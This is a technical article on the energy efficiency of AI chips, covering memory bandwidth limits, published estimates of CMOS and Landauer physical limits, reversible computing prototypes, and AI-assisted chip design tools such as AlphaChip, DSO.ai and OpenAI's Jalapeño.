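| Read 32 bits from main memory (DRAM) on another chip | 640 |

At these rates, reading one FP16 number from DRAM takes 320 picojoules, about as much energy as 210 FP16 multiplications and 210 FP16 additions. If a program uses the number for only one multiplication and one addition, arithmetic that took no energy would save less than 1% of the total. If the program uses the number 210 times, the arithmetic takes about as much energy as the read, and eliminating that energy would save about half.

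Smaller formats make this imbalance worse. Going from FP32 to 8-bit integers cuts the energy used for arithmetic by a factor of about 15, but the energy used for reading by only 4, because the energy needed to move a number is proportional to its bits. If a program uses each number 140 times, reading and arithmetic each take about 640 picojoules per number in FP32. In 8-bit integers, reading takes 160 picojoules and arithmetic takes 42. The program becomes only 6.4 times as efficient and spends 79% of its energy on reading.

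#### What this means for language models

When a language model writes a reply for a single user, the chip reads every weight (the numbers the model learned in training) for each token and uses each one once, so memory bandwidth sets the speed. Wccftech lists bandwidths of 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100 and 8 for the GB300 version, and SemiAnalysis also lists 8 for the B300. At rated power, the H100 can read 4.8 gigabytes per joule and the 1,100-watt B300 can read 7.3.

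A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes in FP8. To produce one token, an H100 must read all the weights once, which takes about 15 joules. In FP4, the model takes up 35 gigabytes, and a B300 needs about 5 joules per token. Energy efficiency per token therefore improves threefold, compared with 4.3-fold for peak efficiency. Halving the bits contributes a factor of two, and better hardware only a factor of 1.5. Both energy figures could be lower in practice, because a chip may draw less than its rated power while waiting for memory.

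Batching reduces this overhead, but the H100 needs about 300 requests at once before arithmetic rather than memory limits its speed. In FP4, the B300 needs about 420 and Rubin about 460. An operator with too few simultaneous users, or with users who want fast replies, can't form such large batches and gets less benefit from each new chip than its peak figure suggests. Batching also doesn't help with data that belongs to a single request, such as the stored context of a long conversation.

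From the H100 to the B300, memory bandwidth per watt grew at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.8 years, even slower than its long-run rate of doubling every 3.9 years. Programs limited by memory bandwidth gain little from more energy-efficient arithmetic.

### Possible replacements for the old sources

#### Stacked memory

Rubin uses the fourth generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in the same package. Rubin reads 19.2 terabytes a second from this memory, 2.4 times as much as the B300 does from its own. But Rubin's reported power rating is 2.1 times as high, so its bandwidth per watt is only about 15% better.

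Stacking dies directly on top of each other would shorten the path data travels. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as its stacks of N2 dies. Stacks are hard to cool because each layer adds power without adding surface to cool. Yu and Wentzlaff found that liquid cooling could cool a limited number of layers.

#### Packaging and optical links

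Larger packages keep more traffic off the links between servers, which are slower and less efficient. Package size is measured in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so it limits the size of a single die. The B300 joins two reticle-sized dies with a 10-terabyte-per-second link. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 reticles in area and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory. TSMC has not said how much energy this would save per operation. A package with five times as many dies does more work but also draws about five times the power, unless the shorter links save a great deal.

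Optical links carry data as light, which loses less energy over distance than current in a wire. TSMC says that placing the optical components inside the chip package doubles their power efficiency compared with plug-in modules on the circuit board, and it planned to start production in 2026. The saving applies only to the links, so if they used 10% of a data center's power, doubling their efficiency would cut the total by 5%.

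#### Power from the back of the chip

In most chips, the wires that supply power share the front of the silicon with the wires that carry signals. The power wires are thin and lose some voltage on the way to the transistors, so the supply voltage has to be set higher. TSMC's A16 process moves them to the back of the chip, where they can be thicker, which reduces the loss and leaves more room for signal wires at the front. TSMC's target is a 15–20% reduction in power compared with N2P, or an 8–10% increase in speed. The power saving would equal six to eight months of progress at 40% a year. Later nodes can refine the method, but the gain from moving the wires is available only once.

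#### New architectures

The largest claimed gains are for designs that avoid DRAM. Chips from Groq, a maker of inference processors, hold a model's weights in on-chip memory, which by Dally's estimates takes less than a tenth as much energy to read as DRAM. NVIDIA projects that adding racks of Groq chips to its Rubin racks will raise throughput per megawatt by up to 35 times for selected trillion-weight models at selected response speeds.

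NVIDIA's researchers measured a more modest gain on a small test chip made with TSMC's 5-nanometer process. Dally reports that the chip performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, nearly eight times the B300's FP4 rating, with almost no loss of accuracy on BERT, an early language model. Half of the input values were zeros, and the figure covers a single small accelerator without the DRAM and networking of a complete product.

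Much of the gain also came from running at 0.46 volts, where the clock is slow. The chip's lowest listed frequency is 152 megahertz, compared with 1,760 at 1.05 volts. At the lowest frequency, matching the B300's FP4 speed would take about 43,000 copies, which would cover about 6,600 square millimeters, or nearly eight reticles. The B300 uses two. Existing transistors can reach this efficiency, but they need about four times the silicon area, and density improvements have slowed more than any other part of manufacturing progress.

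## Estimates of the physical limits

NVIDIA's slow test chip performs about six times as many 4-bit operations per joule as Rubin. Published estimates of the physical maximum are about 50 times the test chip's efficiency for chips built on today's principles, and about 300,000 times its efficiency for any machine that erases bits as it computes.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat. Take a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and reset it to 0. Two possible states have become one, so the bit's entropy has fallen by k_B ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum heat is

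k_B T ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

One joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures. The lowest-energy switch in a present-day CMOS gate uses about 35,000 times the minimum energy needed for one erasure.

*A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) points out that this figure is the minimum for each bit of information lost, although people often quote it as the minimum for any logic operation. Different operations lose different amounts. An AND gate with two random inputs loses about 1.2 bits, because three of the four input combinations give the same output, 0. An operation that loses no information has no such minimum.

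The loss also depends on the data. DeBenedictis and colleagues analyzed a memory cell that receives a value to store 1% of the time, and only 1% of those values differ from the one already stored. The cell's minimum loss is 0.0006 k_B T per step, about a thousandth of the usual figure. Building the same function from ordinary gates raises the minimum to 2.9 k_B T, because the gates discard intermediate results.

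### The limit for CMOS chips

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how efficient a conventional chip could become. They meant a digital chip that represents data as electric charge, keeps memory separate from logic, and loses the energy of each switch as heat. They chose 4-bit operations because narrow formats give the highest figure, and split the energy of each operation into two terms:

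energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × wires × voltage²)

| Quantity | Most optimistic | Least optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per meter) | 20 | 200 |
| Average wire length (nanometers) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
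| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

#### Switching

The energy per switch is about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit because a working chip needs reliable bits. An energy barrier separates a stored 0 from a stored 1, and the chance that heat flips the bit is roughly e^(−barrier ÷ k_B T). With a barrier equal to the Landauer limit, k_B T ln 2, that chance is one half.

To estimate the number of switches, Ho and colleagues started from a published 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. They rounded its 368 transistors down to 300 to allow for a design that needs fewer. Their lower estimate is 30, because only about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch in each cycle. Their upper estimate of 3,000 assumes that every transistor switches and that control logic takes ten times as many transistors as the arithmetic.

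That overhead estimate is based on the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and a 1.83-gigahertz clock. This works out to 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation per clock cycle. If a third of those transistors serve FP16, each operation still uses about ten times the roughly 4,800 transistors that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

Multiplying the two ranges gives between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule for switching alone. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.9 × 10¹⁶.

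#### Wires

Wire capacitance has stayed near 200 picofarads per meter since at least 2007, and the industry's 2022 roadmap forecast no improvement for 15 years. Ho and colleagues nevertheless allowed for a tenfold reduction. They set the average wire length at five times the spacing between transistors, roughly the ratio in current chips. The roadmap projects that spacing to reach 38 nanometers by 2037, and they took 2.5 nanometers as the smallest that might be possible. They also assumed that each switch charges one wire.

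In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but its current when on would be only four times its current when off. Ho and colleagues considered that unworkable in complex logic and set their minimum at 100 millivolts.

The paper lists a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule for the wires. The upper end looks like an error, since the most optimistic values multiply to 1.3 × 10¹⁹, and the paper's discussion of leakage uses 10¹⁹. The final estimate is calculated from the separate quantities, so the error shouldn't affect it.

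#### Leakage

Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the final model. At the rate they cite for flat transistors, a chip with 80 billion of them would leak 520 watts, most of the H100's rated power. But the industry has since adopted FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, and the same calculation for a low-leakage FinFET design gives 0.01 watts.

#### The combined estimate

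Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and added the two terms. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five), so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶. The mean is lower than the midpoints of the two terms would suggest, because in most draws one term is much larger than the other and determines the total.

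### The gap in 2023 and in 2026

The estimate is for 4-bit operations, while the H100's figure of 1.4 trillion operations per joule is for FP16. Ho and colleagues converted the estimate to FP16 by dividing it by 16, because a multiplier for numbers four times as long needs about 16 times as many gates. The resulting limit is 290 trillion FP16 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's figure. Epoch AI's summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times for the possible improvement.

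Rubin's efficiency can be compared with the estimated limit without any conversion. At the 2.3 kilowatts that Tom's Hardware reports, Rubin performs 15 trillion FP4 operations per joule, and the limit is about 310 times higher. For a whole 100-megawatt site, NVIDIA's figures imply that the limit is about 340 times higher.

The conversion explains why the gap seems to have widened despite three years of progress. Dividing by 16 assumes that a chip gains 16-fold in going from 16 bits to 4, but Rubin gains less than ninefold. In FP16, by the original method, Rubin is about 170 times below the limit. The direct FP4 comparison is better because both the estimate and the chip are meant for FP4.

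### A limit based on erasures alone

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) accept the 200-fold figure for current technology but estimate a gain of about six orders of magnitude if chips approach the Landauer limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* is their rough research note for Forethought, a research group.

The estimate starts from 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits. Allowing a little for intermediate steps brings this to roughly 10 erasures, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The estimate for chips of the time is about 10¹³ operations per joule, so the gap is a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

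Their limit is more than 6,000 times the estimate for CMOS. Three differences account for this.

| | CMOS estimate (midpoint) | Erasures alone | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch or erasure (joules) | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 60 |
| Switches or erasures per operation | 300 | 10 | 30 |
| Energy for wires | included | left out | 4 |

The figure of 10 erasures is the most questionable. It includes little beyond the difference between the operation's input and output, so reaching it would require a circuit that discards almost none of its intermediate results. Ordinary gates discard them constantly. A machine near this limit would need to do most of its internal work reversibly, even though Davidson and colleagues present it as the limit for non-reversible computing.

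### The limits in years

The table shows how long steady progress would take to close each gap at three of the rates reported above: 40% a year for leading AI hardware, a doubling every 1.57 years for NVIDIA's top GPUs in FP16, and a doubling every 4.6 years from manufacturing alone.

| Room for improvement | Doublings | 40% a year | Doubling every 1.57 years | Doubling every 4.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
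| 200 times (H100, 2023) | 7.6 | 16 years | 12 years | 35 years |
| 310 times (Rubin, 2026) | 8.3 | 17 years | 13 years | 38 years |
| 3 million times (erasures alone) | 21.5 | 44 years | 34 years | 99 years |

If performance per watt improves by 40% a year, a fivefold error in the estimated CMOS limit changes the date of reaching it by less than five years. Ho and colleagues give a 50% chance that improvement stops before another 200-fold gain. The true chance is probably higher, because their model estimates the most that CMOS could achieve, and cost could stop progress well short of that.

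At the CMOS limit, a year-long training run that used as much energy as the world did in 2021 could perform about 10³⁵ FP16 operations. Epoch AI estimates that this is about ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

### How reliable the estimates are

Engineers have already passed some earlier limits. Ho and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Michael Frank, which put the maximum for the technology of the time at around 10 billion FP64 operations per joule. KAIROS, a complete supercomputer, now performs 73 billion per joule. Frank's figure was for 2005 technology and came without a margin of error, so later chips don't strictly refute it, but it would have been wrong as a limit on later technology. Forecasters in the early 2000s also expected leakage to account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade, but a 2013 study found that switching still used more.

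Both forecasts assumed that transistors would stay much as they were. The CMOS estimate is less exposed to that error because it allows for transistors far smaller than today's, but some of its optimistic values may be impossible to achieve together.

At room temperature, for example, changing a transistor's current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts, so a transistor running at 0.1 volts can carry at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. If it also leaks as little as Ho and colleagues assume in their best case, its current when on is so small that charging even the shortest wire in their range would take 0.2 to 1 microseconds, hundreds of times as long as a clock cycle on the H100. A leakier transistor would be faster, but its leakage would no longer be negligible.

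The allowance for better wires is also generous. If wire spacing and voltage reach the roadmap's 2037 figures, capacitance does not fall, and each operation uses 300 wires, the wires alone would limit a chip to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. That is only 16 times Rubin's figure, or about eight years of progress at 40% a year. The model also leaves out accesses to main memory, which already take far more energy than arithmetic.

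However, the definition of CMOS excludes several technologies that could raise the limit, including analog circuits, optical links, memory that computes where the data is stored, and carbon nanotube wires. Number formats below 4 bits would also raise it, if models can use them.

### Reversible computing

A reversible computer avoids the Landauer limit by never erasing a bit. Each of its gates has a different output for every possible input, so the input can always be recovered. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. Applying it twice restores the original values.

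The machine still accumulates intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy the design was meant to save. Instead, it copies out its answer and then runs the computation backward, which returns its working memory to a blank state. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a program for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, lists the overheads as extra wires, leftover outputs and the work of un-computing.

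Reversible logic saves little unless the circuit also recovers the energy stored on its wires. In an ordinary gate, the sudden rush of current turns energy into heat. Adiabatic circuits raise and lower the supply voltage gradually. If a wire of capacitance C charges through a resistance R over a time t much longer than RC, the loss is about

C × V² × (RC ÷ t)

so doubling the time halves the loss. The charge then flows back to the power supply, which stores the energy for the next cycle.

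Halving the speed therefore halves the energy per operation, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip using half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising application because AI programs already divide their work among many processors.

The economics are much less favorable. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At those prices, a buyer who doubled the number of chips to halve the energy would spend another $30,000 to save $1,500. The trade would be worthwhile only if reversible chips were far cheaper or power much scarcer. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency, but achieving all of it through slower operation would take about 4,000 times as many circuits.

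#### Prototypes

The most advanced prototype is Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, describes it as the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself.

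A 30% saving equals about one year of progress at 40% a year, and matches the saving TSMC claims for its N5 process over N7. That May, Vaire had claimed that early tests of its components pointed to a 50% saving (Kahn, 2025). Vaire told eeNews Europe that its first chip, made on a 22-nanometer process, contained simple, unoptimized shift registers and adders because its engineers had concentrated on the power supply. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, Peddie (2026) still described the company's chips as proofs of concept. Vaire has aimed for a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

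*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) counts about a dozen programs that built adiabatic CMOS chips. Many of the chips worked, but none reached commercial complexity. DeBenedictis blames the inductors, the coils that store the recovered energy. Nearly as much power flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, so the coils must take in and return almost all of it every cycle. Ordinary coils lose too much of it.

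DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which must stay cold. He calculates that one layer of them could be enough for a chip that controls a quantum computer and already operates near 4 kelvin, but that an AI chip like NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

Better inductors would not remove every loss. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) reports three further losses in simulations of small adiabatic circuits, including a 2-bit multiplier. One of these losses comes from the complexity of the logic, so results from simple gates may overstate the efficiency of adiabatic circuits.

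Superconducting devices have come much closer to the Landauer limit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a niobium film. They pushed the vortex back and forth between two resting places at 4.2 kelvin. In the best case, with a push strong enough to move the vortex every time, each cycle used about four times the energy of the Landauer limit at that temperature. The steady push could not erase the bit, but in their simulations, erasing it used no more than ten times the limit.

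Cooling gives no advantage over the room-temperature limit. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to 300 kelvin, and the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin is lower by almost exactly the same factor. With ideal refrigeration included, the vortex bit would still use at least four times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators are much less efficient. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that refrigeration considerably shrinks the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. The experiment also moved only one memory bit, while a processor would need billions of bits and logic to connect them.

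## Automated optimization of chips that people designed

Getting near the physical limits would take new transistors and wires, but arranging a chip's gates better can also make it more efficient. Engineers decide what the chip should do, and many circuits and layouts will do it, some with much less energy than others. Software has searched for the more efficient ones for decades. Engineers stopped drawing whole processors by hand long ago, so that software is the right baseline for new AI tools.

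### What design software already did

The chip-design researcher Igor Markov says in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that design software "has always been a type of AI, because it automated what people did". He recalls that people once thought of routing wires as a distinctly human skill, but undergraduates now learn the shortest-path algorithms that do it. Ordinary programs also handle logic synthesis, which turns RTL code into gates and once looked too abstract to automate. Placement programs routinely outperform human designers.

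Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe two of the older approaches to placement. RePlAce, an academic program, treats the parts of a circuit as electric charges that repel each other, so they spread out wherever they crowd together. Simulated annealing starts with a rough layout and changes it at random, for instance by swapping two blocks or mirroring one. It keeps every change that lowers the layout's cost, and it keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

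e^(−Δ ÷ T)

T is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls, so the program accepts changes that worsen the layout more often at first than later. These changes let it escape layouts that no single swap would improve.

Engineers kept a larger role in placing macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays. One section of a chip can contain hundreds of macros, and their positions constrain everything the software places afterward. Commercial programs can also place macros. Since 2019, Cadence, a major supplier of design software, has sold a tool that places them together with ordinary gates.

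### AlphaChip

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program could place macros in under six hours. They described its layouts as "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power. The method, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning: a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts its behavior to score higher. As Cheng and colleagues describe the public version, each attempt at a layout has four steps:

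1. The program divides the chip area into a grid and groups the ordinary gates into clusters.
2. It places the macros one at a time, each at the center of a grid cell.
3. After the last macro, a conventional method positions the clusters.
4. The program calculates a cost for the layout. The reward is the negative of that cost.

The cost combines wire length, density (how tightly the parts are packed) and congestion (how many wires need the same space). Engineers call it a proxy cost because it stands in for results that take much longer to calculate. It does not include power directly. Wire length affects power, but so does how often each wire switches, which the cost does not measure.

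Unlike simulated annealing, AlphaChip can learn from earlier chips. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google first pre-trains it on blocks from previous TPUs, such as memory controllers and network circuits. Pre-training adjusts a neural network that represents how the parts of a chip connect, so what AlphaChip learns on one block can carry over to the next. Google then runs the trained program on the new chip's blocks.

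Google used AlphaChip's layouts in the TPU v5e, the v5p and Trillium. Google DeepMind reports that the program designed more of the floorplan in each new generation and that its layouts had shorter wires than those by Google's engineers. Google also used AlphaChip for Axion, a general-purpose processor, and the chip company MediaTek built on it for its own designs.

Google DeepMind's charts for the three TPUs cover the number of blocks and wire length, but not power. AlphaChip's effect on power is probably small. If wires accounted for half of a block's switching energy and AlphaChip shortened all of them by 5%, that energy would fall by 2.5%.

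#### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other researchers soon questioned whether AlphaChip was better than older software. "Stronger Baselines", a 2022 study from Google itself, claimed that well-implemented simulated annealing beat it. Cheng and colleagues then rebuilt the missing parts of the method and reached a similar conclusion on public designs. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, cross-checked the two evaluations and concluded that Google's method was slower than simulated annealing and commercial software and gave worse results than either of them or human designers. Markov adds that no reinforcement-learning method finished in the top five of an open research contest in 2023.

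Google's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), mainly objects that Cheng and colleagues skipped pre-training. Google had pre-trained the program for 48 hours before producing its main results, while the replication trained it from scratch on every chip. The reply compares skipping this step to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. It also objects to the amount of computing and the age of the manufacturing processes used in the replication.

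Cheng and colleagues have since revised their paper to test these objections, in a version that dates from November 2025 or later.

| Google's objection | Change in the revised study |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from the trained model that Google released in August 2024, and separately tried pre-training from Google's instructions |
| Too little computing | Raised the number of data-collection jobs from 26 to 256, with eight GPUs for training |
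| Training may have ended too early | Doubled the training rounds from 200 to 400, and repeated failed runs on the largest designs |
| Designs used 45- and 12-nanometer processes | Added 7-nanometer designs, including one from Google |

Google had used 512 data-collection jobs, but its documentation indicates that more jobs speed up training without improving the result. The revised study also used a stronger version of simulated annealing, which achieved up to 26% lower proxy cost than the earlier version in the same time with a quarter of the computing resources. Simulated annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip. Enlarged versions of Google's 7-nanometer design exposed further problems with stability and the amount of computing needed.

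Google's earlier publications also seem to weaken the pre-training objection. Cheng and colleagues point out that the *Nature* paper shows pre-training improving only running time and proxy cost, not the power, timing and area results in its main table. In 2022, the documentation for Google's public code described results without pre-training as comparable to or better than the paper's.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. *That Chip Has Sailed* notes that Andrew Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, one of the methods that Google claimed to beat. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* describes Markov as a scientist at Synopsys, a competitor. Google's researchers were defending their own work. These interests matter less for Cheng and colleagues' results than for the others, because Cheng and colleagues published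 their code, designs and scripts, and anyone with a license for the Cadence tools can repeat the test.

On public designs, the evidence favors the critics. That evidence can't show how well AlphaChip works on TPUs, because Google has not released the TPU blocks. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several TPU generations, so they are good enough to manufacture, and it reports that they have shorter wires than its engineers' layouts. But it has not published a comparison with the best conventional software on the same blocks. According to Communications of the ACM, the researcher Patrick Madden argued that Google could run the public benchmarks itself if the method worked.

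*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats matching expert layouts as a goal, and says AlphaChip learns inefficiently from its attempts. One reason is that the program receives no useful score until it has placed every macro, so it is hard to tell which placement helped. The paper favors learning the reward from expert layouts, because quality also depends on factors that wire length doesn't measure, such as how current reaches each part of the chip.

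The dispute provides little evidence about power savings. Cheng and colleagues used a commercial tool to calculate power, timing and area after routing, which is a better test than the proxy cost. But the tool estimates the power of one design block from its layout, not the power of a working computer.

### Searching the settings of existing tools

DSO.ai, from Synopsys, searches for better settings for layout software without changing the software itself. Placement and routing programs have many settings, such as how tightly to pack the gates and how much timing margin to leave. Engineers traditionally choose settings from experience, run the program, study the result and try again. DSO.ai automates that loop, and Cadence sells a similar tool called Cerebrus.

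According to Tom's Hardware, customers have used DSO.ai on more than 100 chips that went to production. Synopsys reports that the tool more than tripled productivity and cut power by up to 25% for customers including STMicroelectronics and SK hynix. These are the vendor's figures for its best cases. The power saving also depends as much on the old settings as on the tool, since a team that had already tuned its settings well would save less.

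The saving doesn't compound from one chip to the next. A new chip on a new process needs a new search, so a team must use the tool again just to keep its advantage. Saving another 25% would require a better search method or a wider choice of settings.

Markov told Tom's Hardware that many of the useful applications of AI in chip design are mundane. For example, engineers sometimes describe a chip's power wiring in ordinary language, and AI can turn that description into a formal one in a couple of hours instead of a couple of days, though someone still has to check the output. Markov expects more from AI that manages the whole process, for instance by recognizing when a run is going to fail and should be restarted.

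### Learned arithmetic circuits

NVIDIA has applied reinforcement learning to much smaller pieces of a chip, including the adder, a circuit that appears throughout a processor. When two binary numbers are added, each digit of the answer can depend on a carry from any digit to its right. The simplest adder passes the carry along one digit at a time, which takes 64 steps for 64-bit numbers. A prefix adder combines the digits into pairs, then the pairs into fours and so on, which takes only six levels but requires more gates and wires. A vast number of other designs fall between these two, and they differ in speed, area and power.

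*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a newsletter article, describes PrefixRL, a program that searches circuit designs. The program receives a reward for meeting a timing target with as little area and power as possible. One of its 64-bit adders takes up 25% less area than a design from standard industry tools. Bill Dally of NVIDIA called the circuits "bizarre" and estimated that they were 20–30% better than human designs.

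However, a better adder saves only a small part of the energy a calculation uses. By Horowitz's estimates, when a chip multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a 32-bit sum, the addition takes a third of the energy. An adder that used 25% less energy would cut the energy of the combined operation by about 8%, or by less than that if the energy for fetching the numbers is included in the total.

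Another NVIDIA program, NVCell, designs standard cells, the small reusable layouts for logic gates and storage elements. NVIDIA must redesign about 2,500–3,000 of them for each new manufacturing process. One part of the program generates layouts by trial and selection, and a reinforcement-learning agent then fixes violations of the factory's rules, such as wires that are too close together. The job once took eight engineers about ten months, but NVCell finishes it overnight on one GPU. Its cells are as good as or better than human designs in area, power and speed.

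NVCell mainly saves engineering time. But every logic circuit on a chip consists of standard cells, so even a small power saving in the most common cells would apply almost everywhere, unlike a saving in one adder.

Two results from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest that automated design gains less where people have already done more work. Their system, ArchAgent, uses Google's AlphaEvolve to design rules for which data a processor should discard from its fast on-chip memory. On Google's workloads for multi-core processors, it took two days to find a rule that improved speed by 5.3% over the best earlier one. On an older, much-studied set of test programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. These figures measure speed, so the effect on energy would depend on how much power the new logic used.

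### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

OpenAI's models change the RTL code, one stage before synthesis. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published results for the arithmetic units of Jalapeño, its first chip for running trained AI models, and for parts of AMD's flagship GPU design.

A program can change more of a circuit by working on its RTL than by working on its gates. Synthesis can simplify the logic, but it mostly has to keep the code's structure, including where the circuit stores intermediate values. 雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* ("OpenAI and AMD squeeze 14% out of a flagship GPU") gives the example of a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of numbers and sums the products. If the circuit adds the products one after another, the last addition has to wait for the 14 before it. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, the answer is ready after four rounds.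 Both versions perform 15 additions, but they differ in delay, wiring and how many bits the circuit must store between clock ticks.

OpenAI started using its models on Jalapeño in early 2025. In the vector unit, which performs parallel calculations on lists of numbers, they found savings in the circuits for:

- floating-point addition and multiplication
- conversion between number formats
- summing and similar operations
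- special mathematical functions

The models tried different logic, moved work between clock cycles, shared hardware between operations and reduced the amount of stored data. They reworked the matrix unit's circuits for multiplying and adding low-precision numbers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026) ("OpenAI improves chip circuit design with its own AI, by up to 14% on AMD's flagship GPU design") lists the results.

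| Circuit | Reduction in area | Clock cycles to produce a result |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier in the matrix unit | about 15% | 1 instead of 2 |
| One adder | about 15% | 2, as before |
| Whole vector unit | about 13% | not given |
| Whole matrix unit | about 10% | not given |

The last two figures are the design team's estimates. They cover only the area of standard cells, which excludes large memory blocks and empty space between cells. Area is only a rough guide to energy. Smaller circuits usually have less capacitance and leakage, but shrinking a circuit that is idle most of the time saves little switching power. Shrinking a storage element that receives a clock signal on every cycle may save more power than its share of the area suggests.

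Some of the savings may also disappear in the layout. 雷峰网 explains that two operations can share one adder if they never need it at the same time, which reduces the number of gates. But the shared adder needs extra circuits to select its inputs and longer wires to bring data from both places. Designers can count the removed gates after synthesis, but they can't measure the full effect of the wires until after placement and routing.

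OpenAI confirmed that the optimized circuits worked on the finished chip. That is strong evidence that the changes were correct, but it doesn't measure how much power they saved. Measuring the saving would require a second chip with the original circuits.

#### How much the block savings explain

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip as a whole completed 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems.

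| Model | Compared with | Tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño | Same, NVIDIA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 |

The calculation uses each chip's rated power: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño drew at most 550 watts in sustained use on these workloads. Using that figure would raise its score by at least 27%, but a fair comparison would also need the measured power of NVIDIA's chips. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) ran their benchmark on the chip at OpenAI's invitation and found that it beat every NVIDIA, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test.

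Savings of 10–13% in individual blocks are far too small to explain an advantage of 50–90%. OpenAI mainly credits the overall design, which keeps data close to the circuits that use it and treats the chip, memory, network and software as one system.

The arithmetic savings helped the team fit more computing into the chip on schedule. OpenAI went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and credits AI with much of that speed. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Both figures can be right because they start at different points, but neither shows how long the same team would have taken without AI.

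### AMD's GPU circuits

AMD's designs were a harder test, because its engineers had already spent years optimizing them. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA) over those designs. The models rewrote RTL for circuits that calculate, control other circuits or move data. Synopsys tools then checked whether each rewritten circuit still behaved like the original and estimated its power, speed and area.

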